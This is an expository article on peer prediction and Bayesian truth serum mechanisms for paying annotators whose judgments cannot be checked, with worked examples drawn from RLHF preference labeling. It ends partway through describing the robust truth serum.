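# Paying annotators for honest judgments without an answer key: peer prediction and truth serums

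## The problem of paying for judgments that cannot be checked

Peer prediction rules and truth serums are methods of paying people for judgments that nobody can check. The buyer scores each person's report against other people's reports, using a rule designed so that, in theory, an honest report earns the most. Economists and computer scientists have worked on these methods mainly since 2004, for use in product reviews, opinion surveys, peer grading and online piecework. They call the general problem information elicitation without verification. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024) reviews more than 25 proposed solutions.

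In a typical case, an AI company pays an annotator to rate chatbot answers. She reads a user's question and the chatbot's answer, decides whether the answer is acceptable, and clicks a button. Her private opinion is called her signal, and the rating she clicks is her report. To form a good opinion, she may have to look up a fact or work through code, which can take several minutes, while clicking takes a second. The company, called the "requester" in crowd work, sees only the click.

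Often the requester has nothing to compare an annotator's judgment with. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, give several reasons. There may be no objective fact, as with the "quality" of a product. The fact may be private, as when only a product's owner knows how often it breaks down. Or it may come to light too late to serve as a basis for pay. Checking can also cost too much. Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, point out that checking every judgment would mean redoing the whole job, and they consider random checks very wasteful at the scale that good incentives would need. Where the truth is available, Lehmann advises using it instead of methods that work without an answer key.

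### Preference labels in RLHF

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) depends on judgments of this kind. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes it in three steps. First, engineers train a language model to respond to users' questions. Second, they collect preference labels by having annotators compare two or more answers to the same prompt and say which is better. They use these labels to fit a reward model, which scores the quality of any answer. Third, the language model writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Lambert stresses that the answer an annotator chooses is only better than the alternatives shown, and all of the answers may be wrong.

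The usual bridge from labels to numbers is the Bradley-Terry model, which Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, write out as follows. If the reward model gives two answers the scores r1 and r2, the probability that a person prefers the first is

e^r1 / (e^r1 + e^r2).

Only the difference between the scores matters. A difference of 0 corresponds to an even split, and a difference of 2.2 to a 90 percent preference for the first answer. Engineers choose the scores that best fit the labels, so errors in the labels carry over to the reward model. Liu and colleagues describe a careless annotator as one who flips a coin. If 90 percent of careful annotators would prefer the first answer but 30 percent of all labels are coin flips, the first answer wins 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 78 percent of the time, and the fitted difference shrinks from 2.2 to about 1.3. The reward model still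 ranks the two answers correctly but understates the preference for the first. A bias that many annotators share does more damage, because it can reverse the ranking. Lambert lists preferences for long answers and for certain formatting among the biases that models learn from labels.

### Careless, dishonest and eager to please

Carelessness is the most common fault. Under flat pay, which is the same whatever the annotator reports, someone who cares only about money has no reason to read anything. According to Lehmann, any effort is then irrational if it is at all burdensome. Dasgupta and Ghosh imagine a worker who screens images for objectionable content and declares them all clean without looking. They contrast such workers with product reviewers, who have already formed an opinion by using the product and need a reason only to share it. The worker forms an opinion only because the task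 calls for one. Actual annotators may not be so calculating. Liu and colleagues do not assume bad intentions, and they mention exhaustion and lack of expertise as common causes of poor labels. Better pay may help with exhaustion, but it will not give annotators the expertise they lack.

In deliberate misreporting, the annotator does the work and forms an opinion but reports a different one. Miller and colleagues mention raters who want to be nice, fear retaliation or have a conflict of interest. Liu and colleagues cite a model by Hao and Duan in which annotators misstate their preferences to pull the combined result toward their own interests. An anonymous worker who rates a stranger's chatbot has few such motives, but a badly designed payment can give her a reason to misreport if she earns more by reporting what others will probably report than by reporting what she thinks.

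Some annotators also give the answers the requester seems to want. Psychologists see the same problem in experiments, where they use the term "demand characteristics" for cues that let a participant guess what the investigator hopes to find. The term goes back to Orne's *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment* (1962), which opens with a 1908 remark about subjects' cheerful willingness to report whatever the investigator is most eager to see.

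When annotators set aside their own judgment, the motive is often money. Hettiachchi, Holcombe-James and colleagues (2023), in *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations*, interviewed nine workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, about how they label misogynistic tweets. Most put the requester's instructions and expectations above their own judgment, because a requester who dislikes the work can reject it and refuse to pay. "I'm gonna do what my overlord's telling me to," one said. Another, who was long established on the platform, felt free to keep his own stance. Nine interviews do not show how common this deference is, and some of it is appropriate, since a requester who writes down a definition of hate speech wants annotators to apply it. The problem arises when the instructions don't cover a case and annotators guess what the requester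 wants. Lambert lists as an open question whether professional annotators who are told to follow a set of preferences follow those instructions or their own values.

The makers of one toxicity dataset called it inevitable that some annotators would give the answers they thought the makers wanted, as quickly as possible. Their comment appears in a record included in *CrowdWorkSheets* (2022), a framework for documenting annotation work. The makers had chosen to pay well above the minimum and had told annotators that they expected a variety of interpretations.

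It is unclear how strong the pull is in general. *A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics* pooled 252 effect sizes from 52 studies in which investigators deliberately varied cues about the hypothesis. Participants moved toward the hypothesis by about a fifth of a standard deviation on average (g = 0.21), though the effects varied considerably. By contrast, *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* (2025) covers 2,254 people on Prolific, a platform that recruits study participants. Those who learned the hypothesis changed their beliefs about the study but not their behavior. None of the three experiments was an annotation job. The temptation to please may well be greater in annotation, where the requester looks at the answers before deciding whether to pay for them.

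A payment has to address each of these faults differently. A careless annotator has no signal to report, so the expected gain from having one must outweigh the effort of reading. A misreporter already has the signal, and if the motive to lie is weak, a small reward for honesty may be enough. Eagerness to please is the hardest to correct, because several annotators can make the same guess about what the requester wants, and their reports will then agree without revealing what any of them thought. Miller and colleagues mention a related problem in a footnote on "Yes Men", employees who say what they expect the boss to say. A Yes Man has information about the boss's likely view as well as his own, and nobody can fully recover his private opinion from his report.

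### Signals and beliefs: a running example

Suppose a chatbot's answer is good with probability 0.8 and bad with probability 0.2. A careful annotator finds a good answer acceptable 90 percent of the time and a bad one 40 percent of the time, and otherwise flags it. Two annotators read the same answer separately, so for an answer of a given quality, one annotator's mistake does not make the other's more likely. The arithmetic is the same whether "good" and "bad" stand for something the requester could establish at great expense, such as whether the answer contains a buried factual error, or just for whatever makes careful readers tend to agree.

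These numbers form the common prior, the belief that everyone shares, before anyone looks at the answer, about how likely each signal is and how signals are correlated. *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* (2016) lists the common prior as an assumption of peer prediction, along with the assumption that people's information is related. A common prior is a strong assumption because real annotators aren't given these probabilities and may disagree about them.

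A careful annotator finds an answer acceptable 80 percent of the time. Good answers contribute 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 to this total and bad answers contribute 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08. The other 20 percent of signals are flags.

Once she has read the answer, the annotator knows more than the prior told her. Bayes' rule gives the revised belief. The probability that the answer is good, given her signal, is the share of all such signals that come from good answers:

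- After "acceptable": 0.72 / 0.80 = 0.90.
- After "flag": (0.8 × 0.1) / 0.20 = 0.40.

From there she can work out what a second careful annotator, her peer, probably thinks. If her own signal is "acceptable", the answer is good with probability 0.90, and the chance that the peer also finds it acceptable is 0.90 × 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.40 = 0.85. If her own signal is "flag", the chance is 0.40 × 0.90 + 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.60. Out of 1,000 answers, the two annotators' signals fall out on average like this:

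| | Peer: acceptable | Peer: flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own signal: acceptable | 680 | 120 | 800 |
| Own signal: flag | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

An annotator who has flagged an answer therefore still believes that her peer more likely than not found it acceptable, but her confidence is 0.60 instead of 0.85. Miller and colleagues call a signal stochastically relevant when different values of it lead to different beliefs about another person's signal, and they prove that this holds for all but a few coincidental choices of the probabilities. If the two confidence levels were equal, her signal would carry no information about her peer's, and comparing their reports could not reward her for revealing it.

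### Paying for an honest forecast

Forecasters faced a version of the incentive problem long before annotators did, in a setting where the truth does arrive. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, worried that weather forecasters whose superiors graded them by a formula would end up "hedging" or "playing the system" and forecast something other than what they expected. His remedy was a score built on squared errors. In its simplest form, as a reward for a yes-or-no event, it is

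1 - (outcome - forecast)^2,

where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not.

To see why this quadratic score encourages honesty, let p be the forecaster's real belief and q the forecast she states. With probability p the event happens and she receives 1 - (1 - q)^2. With probability 1 - p it does not, and she receives 1 - q^2. Multiplying out, her expected score is

1 - p(1 - p) - (q - p)^2.

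The forecaster cannot influence the term p(1 - p), which reflects how uncertain the event is. The last term penalizes the distance between the probability she states, q, and the one she believes, p, and it is zero only when q = p. If she believes that an event has a 0.60 chance, she expects to score 0.76 by forecasting honestly, about 0.70 by stating 0.85, and 0.60 by claiming that the event is certain.

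Without the squaring, the score would be 1 minus the distance between outcome and forecast. The same person would then expect 0.52 from an honest forecast and 0.60 from claiming certainty, so she would exaggerate.

Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if no forecast has a better expected score than the forecaster's true belief, and strictly proper if every other forecast has a worse one. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, treat the score as a reward to maximize. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, treat it as a penalty to minimize, as Brier did. Both conventions give the same incentive to report honestly. The requester can also multiply the score by a positive amount or add a constant without changing that incentive, and Miller and colleagues multiply the score by enough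 to make effort worthwhile. Their basic model assumes that people care about their average earnings and not about how much those earnings vary. They address risk aversion separately.

Proper scores reward knowledge as well as honesty. Brier published ten actual rain forecasts, and it rained on three of those occasions. On his penalty scale, which runs from 0 for perfect forecasts to 2 for the worst possible, the forecasts scored 0.19. A forecaster who had said 30 percent every time would have scored 0.42.

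### When the outcome is another person's report

When forecasts are scored against a real outcome, honesty is a dominant strategy, meaning that it is the forecaster's best choice whatever anyone else does. An annotator judging chatbot answers has no such outcome, so the rules that researchers have proposed since 2004 score her reports against those of other annotators. Her best choice then depends on how those annotators behave. Lehmann notes that such a rule can offer at most a weaker guarantee, a Bayesian Nash equilibrium.

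In a Nash equilibrium, each person has a plan, and nobody can gain by changing her plan while the others keep theirs. An annotator's plan fixes a report for every signal she might have, for example "report whatever I think" or "always click acceptable". The equilibrium is Bayesian when people hold private signals and use the prior and Bayes' rule to estimate what the others have seen. In a truthful equilibrium, everybody's plan is to be honest, and each person does best by following it provided that the others do too.

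The existence of an honest equilibrium means little by itself. Miller and colleagues observe that if pay does not depend on reports, every combination of plans is an equilibrium, including the honest one, since nobody gains or loses by switching. If reading takes effort, the careful, honest plan is no longer an equilibrium, because annotators do better by not reading. Miller and colleagues therefore look for payments that make honesty strictly better than any other report.

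Even a strict equilibrium holds only as long as annotators trust one another to keep to it. In the running example, an annotator who flags an answer should expect her peer to report "acceptable" with probability 0.60, but only if the peer reads carefully and reports honestly. If the peer clicks "acceptable" on everything, that probability is 1, whatever the annotator saw. Her own reading of the answer then does not help her predict the report that decides her pay.

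## Paying for matching answers and the first peer prediction rule, 2004 to 2005

The simplest way to score annotators against each other is to pay two of them when their answers match, a method called output agreement. Luis von Ahn and Laura Dabbish, computer scientists at Carnegie Mellon University, coined the term in 2008 but had used the method in an online game five years earlier.

### The ESP Game

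*Labeling Images with a Computer Game* (von Ahn and Dabbish, 2004) describes the ESP Game, which pairs two strangers at random and shows them the same image. Neither can see what the other types. Once both have typed the same word, they score points and move on to the next image. A round lasts two and a half minutes, and a pair that agrees on 15 images earns a large bonus. Players are told to think like each other and are never asked to describe the image. But the image is all they have in common, so describing it is the easiest way to match.

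Pairs tend to agree first on very general words, such as "man" or "picture", so the game makes each agreed word a taboo word for that image. Later pairs may not type it, its plural or any phrase containing it, which pushes them toward more specific words and gives the image several labels.

Players who could communicate could agree on an answer without looking at the image. To keep friends from being paired by logging in together, the server starts games only every 30 seconds, and it never pairs two players with the same internet address. A large group could still agree, say on a popular website, to type "a" for every image. Von Ahn and Dabbish proposed to watch for a sudden drop in the time pairs took to agree, and then to match players with recordings of earlier games.

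In four months, 13,630 people produced 1,271,451 labels for 293,760 images. The labels were good. Von Ahn and Dabbish searched for ten randomly chosen labels, and every image returned fitted its label. They also showed 20 images, each with the first six words that players had agreed on, to 15 people who had not played. On average, these judges said they would have used about five of the six words to describe the image, and they judged fewer than 2 percent of the words to be unrelated to it. The 20 images came from the first thousand or so to collect more than five labels, so they may have been easier to label than most. Players also earned points instead of money and had little to gain by cheating.

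Weber, Robertson and Vojnovic point out in *Rethinking the ESP Game* that the game encourages "obvious" labels because these are the most likely to match. Such labels can be correct but add little information, since a language model can often predict them from the labels an image already has.

### Why experts hold back

Lehmann gives the example of a player who recognizes the animal in a picture as an Iberian lynx. If she doubts that her partner will recognize it too, she does better to type "lynx". Lehmann describes output agreement as a guessing game in disguise, in which players earn the most by guessing the majority's opinion. Taboo words only partly solve this problem. Once "lynx" is taboo, so is "Iberian lynx", and "cat" is a safer guess than "Iberian".

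In *Output Agreement Mechanisms and Common Knowledge*, Waggoner and Chen (2014) proved that output agreement always has a strict equilibrium in which both players give the answer that their common knowledge supports. A fact is common knowledge between two players if both know it, both know that the other knows it, and so on without end. If both can tell a lynx from other animals, and each can count on the other to do so, they can settle on "lynx". But if only one of them can recognize the subspecies, they cannot count on each other to name it.

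Waggoner and Chen also proved that no other payment rule can guarantee anything more specific unless its designer makes assumptions about what the players know. The proof in their earlier paper, *Information Elicitation Sans Verification* (2013), uses an expert whose peers cannot tell two cases apart. The peers behave the same way in both cases, so the report that pays the expert best in one case pays her just as well in the other, and she gains nothing by revealing which case she has seen.

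What is common knowledge depends on who is playing. Waggoner and Chen suggest that a group of experts could give high-quality answers under output agreement if the answers are common knowledge in their field. Von Ahn and Dabbish similarly suggested that students might label photographs of their university's faculty with names, where strangers would type "man" or "woman". So a company that wants judgments about code would do better to match programmers with other programmers.

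Players may not report even common knowledge if they think hard about each other. Waggoner and Chen show this with an abstract example, adapted here to annotation. Suppose that 40 percent of chatbot answers are sound, 35 percent have a subtle flaw and 25 percent have a glaring one. An expert notices every flaw but cannot tell which ones other people would notice, and a novice notices only the glaring ones. Each has to say whether an answer is more likely sound or flawed, and both earn a dollar if their judgments match.

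An honest novice says "sound" unless the flaw is glaring. When the expert sees a flaw, there is a 35/60, or 58 percent, chance that it is subtle and the novice will say "sound". The expert therefore earns more on average by also saying "sound", and says it about every answer. A novice who foresees this will do the same, even when the flaw is glaring. Both then call every answer sound, although 60 percent of the answers are flawed and both see the flaw in 25 percent of all answers.

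The outcome is better when the players estimate an average and their pay falls with the squared distance between their two estimates. Waggoner and Chen proved that the same kind of reasoning then leads the players to the estimate that their common knowledge supports.

### When matching pays for honesty

In the running example, an annotator who would flag an answer believes her peer will flag it with probability 0.40 and call it acceptable with probability 0.60. If a match pays a dollar, she expects 40 cents for an honest flag and 60 cents for clicking "acceptable", so she expects to earn more by lying even though her peer is honest.

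She also has no reason to read, because an annotator who clicks "acceptable" on everything matches an honest peer 80 percent of the time, while one who reads carefully and reports honestly matches 0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 76 percent of the time. Unlike the makers of the ESP Game, the requester cannot declare "acceptable" taboo, because it is often the right answer.

Miller and colleagues describe the same problem on the auction site eBay. A buyer who has a bad experience with a highly rated seller will still expect the next buyer to have a good one. If she is rewarded for agreeing with the next buyer's report, she will not report her bad experience.

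Paying for matching answers makes honesty an equilibrium only if an annotator's own signal is also the signal her peer most likely has. Frongillo, Kash and Monroe (2025), in *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports*, call this condition strong diagonalization. *Peer Truth Serum* (2017) calls it "self-dominating" and gives the example of someone who observes x and believes that her peer observed x with probability 0.7 and y with 0.3.

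The same annotators can meet the condition on one set of answers and fail it on another. Suppose only half of the chatbot's answers were good, instead of 80 percent, and the annotators were as accurate as before. An annotator who flagged an answer would then expect her peer to flag it too with probability 0.53, so honest reporting would earn her more on average. Matching therefore works worst when problems are rare, which is when a requester most needs people to report them.

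The false-consensus effect, which Lehmann mentions, may weaken this result. It is the tendency to assume wrongly that most people share one's opinion. An annotator who made this mistake would flag honestly because she would expect her peer to agree. But a requester who relied on the effect would need annotators to stay mistaken, and they could learn from their pay that they were wrong.

Frongillo and colleagues found that output agreement can fail even when the condition seems to hold, because annotators usually have finer impressions than the two buttons allow. In their example, each person's impression is the item's shared quality plus a personal error, both drawn from a standard normal distribution, so the average impression is 0. The requester asks people to report "high" for anything above 0.1. If people received only the signals "high" and "low", someone with a "high" signal would expect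 a peer to share it with probability 0.64, and someone with a "low" signal would expect the same with probability 0.69. Honesty would then be an equilibrium.

An annotator whose impression is 0.11 suspects that her own error has pushed it up a little, so she expects her peer's impression to be closer to the average. She puts the chance that her peer's impression is above 0.1 at about 48 percent, so she reports "low". When others near the threshold do the same, the effective threshold rises, say to 0.13. People just above 0.13 then face the same choice, and the threshold keeps rising until everyone reports "low" about everything. A threshold below the average drifts down until everyone reports "high". Only a threshold of exactly 0 is in equilibrium, and any small error starts the drift. Frongillo and colleagues derived this drift from a model and did not observe it in real annotators.

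### Scoring the forecast behind a report

The first peer prediction rule pays for how well a report predicts a peer's report, whether or not the two match. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2002) set out an early form of it in a working paper on recommender systems, where each buyer's report was used to predict a later buyer's. The full version appeared in *Management Science* in 2005.

As before, the annotator only reads the answer and clicks "acceptable" or "flag". The requester does the rest in three steps.

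1. The requester picks another annotator of the same answer as her peer.
2. Using the common prior and Bayes' rule, the requester turns her click into a forecast of the peer's report. In the running example, "acceptable" becomes a forecast of 0.85 that the peer will also say "acceptable", and "flag" becomes a forecast of 0.60.
3. The requester compares the forecast with the peer's actual report and pays by a proper scoring rule.

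With the quadratic score, 1 - (outcome - forecast)^2, the payments are as follows:

| | Peer reports "acceptable" | Peer reports "flag" |
|---|---|---|
| She reports "acceptable" (forecast 0.85) | 0.9775 | 0.2775 |
| She reports "flag" (forecast 0.60) | 0.84 | 0.64 |

An annotator who flags an answer earns more when her peer disagrees with her than when he agrees, because her flag still implies a forecast of 0.60 that he will report "acceptable". Compared with reporting "acceptable" herself, flagging earns her somewhat less if he reports "acceptable", the likelier case (0.84 instead of 0.9775), and much more if he flags the answer too (0.64 instead of 0.2775).

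Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on what she thinks of the answer. If she has found a flaw, she expects her peer to say "acceptable" with probability 0.60. She then earns an average of 0.6 × 0.84 + 0.4 × 0.64 = 0.76 by being honest and 0.6 × 0.9775 + 0.4 × 0.2775 = 0.6975 by lying. If she finds the answer acceptable, she expects her peer to say "acceptable" with probability 0.85, and she earns an average of 0.8725 by being honest and 0.81 by lying. So if her peer is honest, she does best to be honest whatever she has seen. She doesn't have to calculate anything as long as she trusts the requester to do it correctly.

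Miller and colleagues prove that this works for any number of possible signals and any strictly proper scoring rule. They illustrate it with the logarithmic rule, which pays the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to what actually happened. The penalty grows without limit as that probability approaches zero, which is a problem when penalizing low-paid annotators.

When reports come in one after another and the requester scores each person against the next, the last person has nobody to be scored against and no reason to be honest. The person before her then can't rely on her report, so she loses her incentive too, and so does everyone before her. Miller and colleagues solve this by scoring the last three people in a ring and keeping their reports secret until all three are in. With ten people, the requester scores the eighth against the ninth, the ninth against the tenth,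 and the tenth against the eighth.

### Stochastic relevance and the price of effort

In the running example, honesty beats lying by 0.0625 after either signal, which is the square of the gap between the two forecasts, (0.85 - 0.60)^2. The gain would be 0.0025 if the forecasts were only 0.05 apart, and zero if they were the same.

This is why the rule needs signals to be stochastically relevant, a much weaker requirement than the one for matching. An annotator who finds a flaw may still think her peer probably saw none, as long as she thinks this less likely than she would have if she had found no flaw.

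Under the peer prediction rule, the requester still cannot reward an expert for identifying an Iberian lynx if nobody else can tell one lynx from another. She expects the same labels from her peers whichever species she sees, so her two signals imply the same forecast. If a few of her peers are experts too, the forecasts differ slightly, and so does her pay.

The rule also has to make reading worthwhile. An annotator who reads and reports honestly expects a score of 0.85, averaged over good and bad answers. One who clicks "acceptable" without reading expects 0.8375, so reading raises her expected score by only 0.0125. Miller and colleagues' remedy is to multiply the scores, which can be expensive. Suppose reading takes three minutes, which she values at 50 cents. The multiplier has to be more than $40 for reading to be worth her time, and she would then earn about $34 per answer.

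The requester can reduce the bill by subtracting a fixed amount from every payment. But if no payment may fall below zero, the requester can subtract at most $11.10, which leaves an average payment of $22.90 for 50 cents' worth of work. A larger deduction would leave some honest annotators owing the requester money. Miller and colleagues suggest collecting a deposit in advance to cover such losses, but it would be hard to ask crowd workers for one.

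The quadratic score is expensive here. The requester could instead pay a little over $2.50 when both annotators accept an answer, a little over $10 when both flag it, and nothing when they differ. These payments would also make it worthwhile for annotators to read the answers and report honestly, at an average of about $2.50 per answer. But to find such payments, the requester must know the probabilities exactly. The computer scientists Jurca and Faltings followed up the 2005 paper by using automated methods to search for the cheapest payments that keep people honest.

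Large swings in pay are a separate problem for people who dislike risk. Miller and colleagues suggest scoring each person against several peers and paying the average, which reduces the effect of being matched with a careless or unusual peer. They also suggest paying in lottery tickets, so that a higher score means a better chance at a fixed prize.

### What the requester has to know

The requester can calculate the forecasts of 0.85 and 0.60 only by knowing the common prior. Lehmann considers this unlikely in most real applications.

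A wrong prior can make the rule reward lying more than honesty. With the quadratic score, an annotator does best to choose whichever of the two forecasts is closer to her own belief. Suppose she thinks that 95 percent of the chatbot's answers are good, while the requester's formula assumes 80 percent. After finding a flaw, she still believes that her peer will say "acceptable" with probability 0.78. That is above 0.725, the midpoint between the forecasts of 0.60 for an honest report and 0.85 for a lie, so she expects about 0.82 for lying and 0.80 for honesty.

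People can also draw different conclusions from the same signal. Waggoner and Chen give the example of two diners who both think a restaurant deserves four stars. If one is picky, or especially fond of Chinese food, the two may expect quite different ratings from other people. The requester's formula would have to account for this difference to keep both diners honest.

Miller and colleagues propose to estimate the probabilities from past ratings. A website could group its products by the share of good ratings each has received, from 10 percent to 90 percent, and count the products in each group. In their illustration, a new product starts with a 0.50 chance of a good rating, and one good rating raises the chance that the next is good to 0.59. If tastes differ, as they do between fans of action movies and fans of romantic comedies, the site would estimate separate probabilities for each group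 of raters. The method assumes that the past ratings were honest. A company that has always used flat pay may have many careless ratings in its history, so it would first need a batch of labels from annotators it trusts.

Some private knowledge will not appear in any history. Miller and colleagues describe an economist on a grant panel who has some idea what computer scientists will like. If the panel asks only for her opinion of a proposal's quality, she may shade it toward her own forecast of the next report. They recommend asking separately about everything that helps to predict that report, such as the proposal's quality from each discipline's point of view. Someone rating chatbot answers could likewise rate accuracy and style separately.

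Annotators may also distrust the payment rule. An honest annotator will sometimes earn less than a dishonest one by bad luck, and she may blame her honesty. Few annotators could check the mathematics, so Miller and colleagues suggest that outside experts or auditors vouch for the system. Even annotators who understand the rule may answer dishonestly, because they can earn more if they all give the same answer.

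Miller and colleagues also consider letting annotators report their prior beliefs, preferably before they see the item, because seeing it may change those beliefs without their noticing. The requester would then not have to guess what annotators expect of one another. Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004, also gets this information from annotators, by asking each to forecast the others' answers.

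## The Bayesian truth serum and its simpler descendants, 2004 to 2019

Prelec published the Bayesian truth serum (BTS) in *Science*. Under BTS, each annotator answers two questions, and the requester combines the replies into a single score.

### Two questions and one score

An annotator first says whether she finds the chatbot's answer acceptable. She then forecasts what share of annotators will find it acceptable and what share will flag it. Once everyone has replied, the requester works out two numbers for each possible reply k:

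- x_k, the share of annotators who chose it.
- g_k, the geometric mean of everyone's forecasts for it. (The logarithm of a geometric mean is the ordinary average of the logarithms.)

An annotator who chose reply k, and who forecast the shares f_1, f_2 and so on, receives

log(x_k / g_k) + α × [x_1 log(f_1 / x_1) + x_2 log(f_2 / x_2) + ...].

The first part, the information score, is positive if her reply is more common than people forecast and negative if it is less common. The part in brackets, the prediction score, is zero for a perfect forecast and negative for any other. The requester can set the weight α to any positive number.

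A minority can therefore earn more than the majority. Prelec (2019), in *"Truth serum" mechanisms for survey research*, describes a survey in which 33 percent of people correctly denied that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, although the group had predicted that only 23 percent would.

If α is 1, the scores of a large group add up to zero whatever people report. The requester can then pay everyone a fixed fee adjusted by their score and know the total bill in advance. Annotators cannot raise their total pay by agreeing on what to say, although doing so could still save them the work of reading.

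### Why an opinion looks more common to those who hold it

An annotator's own opinion is a sample of one from the crowd, so if she has found a flaw, she should raise her estimate of how many others found one. In the running example, an annotator who found a flaw expects 40 percent of annotators to flag the answer, while one who found no flaw expects 15 percent.

She still thinks most people will disagree with her. But she knows that those who disagree will forecast only 15 percent for flags, so she expects the crowd's combined forecast for flags to be too low. Annotators who found the answer acceptable expect 85 percent of the crowd to agree with them, but they expect the flaggers to forecast only 60 percent, so they also expect the combined forecast for their answer to be too low.

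The false-consensus effect is people's tendency to expect others to agree with them. Psychologists first treated it as a bias, but later work reconciled it with Bayesian reasoning, as Baillon (2017) points out in *Bayesian markets to elicit private information*. Even if some of it is bias, it pushes forecasts in the direction that the Bayesian truth serum needs.

### The running example with a large crowd

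Suppose thousands of annotators read the same answer, and all of them report and forecast honestly. The information scores, using natural logarithms, are then as follows:

| | Good answer | Bad answer |
|---|---|---|
| Share reporting "acceptable" | 90% | 40% |
| Geometric mean of forecasts for "acceptable" | 82% | 69% |
| Information score for "acceptable" | 0.09 | -0.54 |
| Share reporting "flag" | 10% | 60% |
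| Geometric mean of forecasts for "flag" | 17% | 27% |
| Information score for "flag" | -0.50 | 0.80 |

An annotator who saw a flaw thinks the answer has a 0.40 chance of being good. Her expected information score is 0.4 × (-0.50) + 0.6 × 0.80, or about 0.28, for flagging it and about -0.29 for calling it acceptable. An annotator who saw no flaw thinks the answer has a 0.90 chance of being good, and her expected score is about 0.03 for calling it acceptable and -0.37 for flagging it. Under output agreement, by contrast, the annotator who saw a flaw did better by hiding it.

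The prediction score rewards annotators for forecasting what they believe. The annotator who saw a flaw believes that 60 percent will answer "acceptable". She expects a prediction score of about -0.14 if she forecasts 60 percent, and about -0.32 if she copies the 85 percent that annotators who saw no flaw will forecast.

BTS also gives annotators a reason to read the answer. With α at 1, honest annotators who read it score zero on average, while those who don't read it do best by clicking "acceptable" and forecasting 80 percent, which scores about -0.14 on average.

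### Why honesty is an equilibrium

Prelec proved that honest answers and honest forecasts form a strict equilibrium in an infinitely large group. The argument is easier for forecasts. One person in such a large group cannot change the actual share of people giving each answer, so her forecast affects only her prediction score. A logarithmic scoring rule computes that score from her forecast and the group's answers, and she does best on average by stating the shares she expects.

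For the answers, the proof relies on a property of the geometric mean. Because its logarithm is an average of logarithms, an annotator's information score is the average, over all her peers, of

log(actual share of her reply / the peer's forecast for it).

Suppose a peer flagged the answer and forecast that 40 percent of the crowd would flag it. If the answer is bad, 60 percent of the crowd flags it, so the ratio of actual to forecast flags is 0.60 / 0.40 = 1.5. This peer believed with probability 0.60 that the answer was bad. If he learned that one other annotator had also flagged it, he would raise that probability to 0.90, again a factor of 1.5.

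The match is not a coincidence. By Bayes' rule, the ratio always equals the factor by which one more signal of that kind would raise the peer's probability of the true state of affairs. So the annotator's score against this peer is

log P(truth | his signal and her report) - log P(truth | his signal).

She cannot affect the second term. The first term is the logarithmic score of the belief he would form if he took her report as honest evidence. If she knew his signal, her own belief would rest on his signal and her real one. Since the logarithmic score is proper, she does best to report her real signal. The same holds for every peer, so it holds for the average.

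With α at 1, the two parts of an annotator's score add up to the logarithm of the probability she gave the truth after seeing her signal, plus a constant that is the same for everyone. If the answer is bad, for example, honest flaggers score 0.72 and honest acceptors score -1.08. The difference of 1.79 is the logarithm of 6, because the flaggers thought a bad answer six times as likely as the acceptors did (0.60 against 0.10). A requester could use these scores to find the best-informed annotators without learning the truth.

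Cvitanić, Prelec and colleagues (2019), in *Incentive Compatible Surveys via Posterior Probabilities*, proved that if a requester wants honesty, a fixed total bill and pay that depends on the probability each person gave to the truth, then under some technical conditions honest people's scores must take the same logarithmic form as in BTS. They also caution that "truth" here means the actual distribution of opinions in the crowd. An economist who can predict how many colleagues expect high inflation may not be good at predicting inflation itself.

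### What the truth serum assumes

BTS still requires annotators to share a prior, although the requester no longer has to know it. It also requires annotators with the same signal to hold the same beliefs about the crowd, and those with different signals to hold different beliefs.

Two annotators may flag the same answer for different reasons and so expect different numbers of other flags. One who has caught a glaring falsehood expects many. A programmer who has found an obscure bug may expect fewer flags than the crowd will forecast, and she would then score higher by calling the answer acceptable. Baillon notes that BTS can handle a mixture of experts and non-experts if the requester offers four replies, so that people state their expertise along with their opinion. But the requester has to know which differences matter, and everyone has to forecast the shares of four replies instead of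 two.

The group must also be large. *A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Small Populations* (Jens Witkowski and David Parkes, 2014), a corrected version of a 2012 conference paper, shows how BTS can fail with three people. In its example, an honest person expects a total score of -0.45 and a liar expects 0.30.

The same thing happens in the running example. Prelec's formula for finite groups compares an annotator with each of the others in turn and leaves both members of the pair out of the count. With three annotators, only one report remains. The formula also counts one imaginary report of each kind, to avoid taking the logarithm of zero. Flags then make up a third of the count if the remaining annotator accepted the answer, compared with his forecast of 15 percent, and two-thirds if he flagged it, compared with his forecast of 40 percent. Flags are surprisingly common in both cases, so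 an annotator who found the answer acceptable expects a higher information score for flagging it (0.76 per comparison) than for reporting it as acceptable (-0.29).

The required group size depends on the prior, which the requester doesn't know. Witkowski and Parkes also point out that anyone who forecasts 0 or 100 percent risks an infinitely negative score.

### A robust version for three or more people

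Witkowski and Parkes's robust Bayesian truth serum uses the same two questions but works for any group of three or more annotators. To pay one of them, the requester picks two others, a reference and a peer, and proceeds as follows.

1. Take the reference's forecast, y, of the share of annotators who will report "acceptable". Let d be the smaller of y and 1 - y.
2. Turn the annotator's own report into a "shadow" forecast. If she reported "acceptable", the shadow forecast is y + d. If she flagged the answer, it is y - d.
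3. Score the shadow forecast against the peer's report with the quadratic score, 1 - (outcome - forecast)^2, where the outcome is 1 if the peer reported "acceptable" and 0 if he flagged the answer. This is her information score.
4. Score her own forecast against the peer's report in the same way. This is her prediction score, and her pay is the sum of the two.

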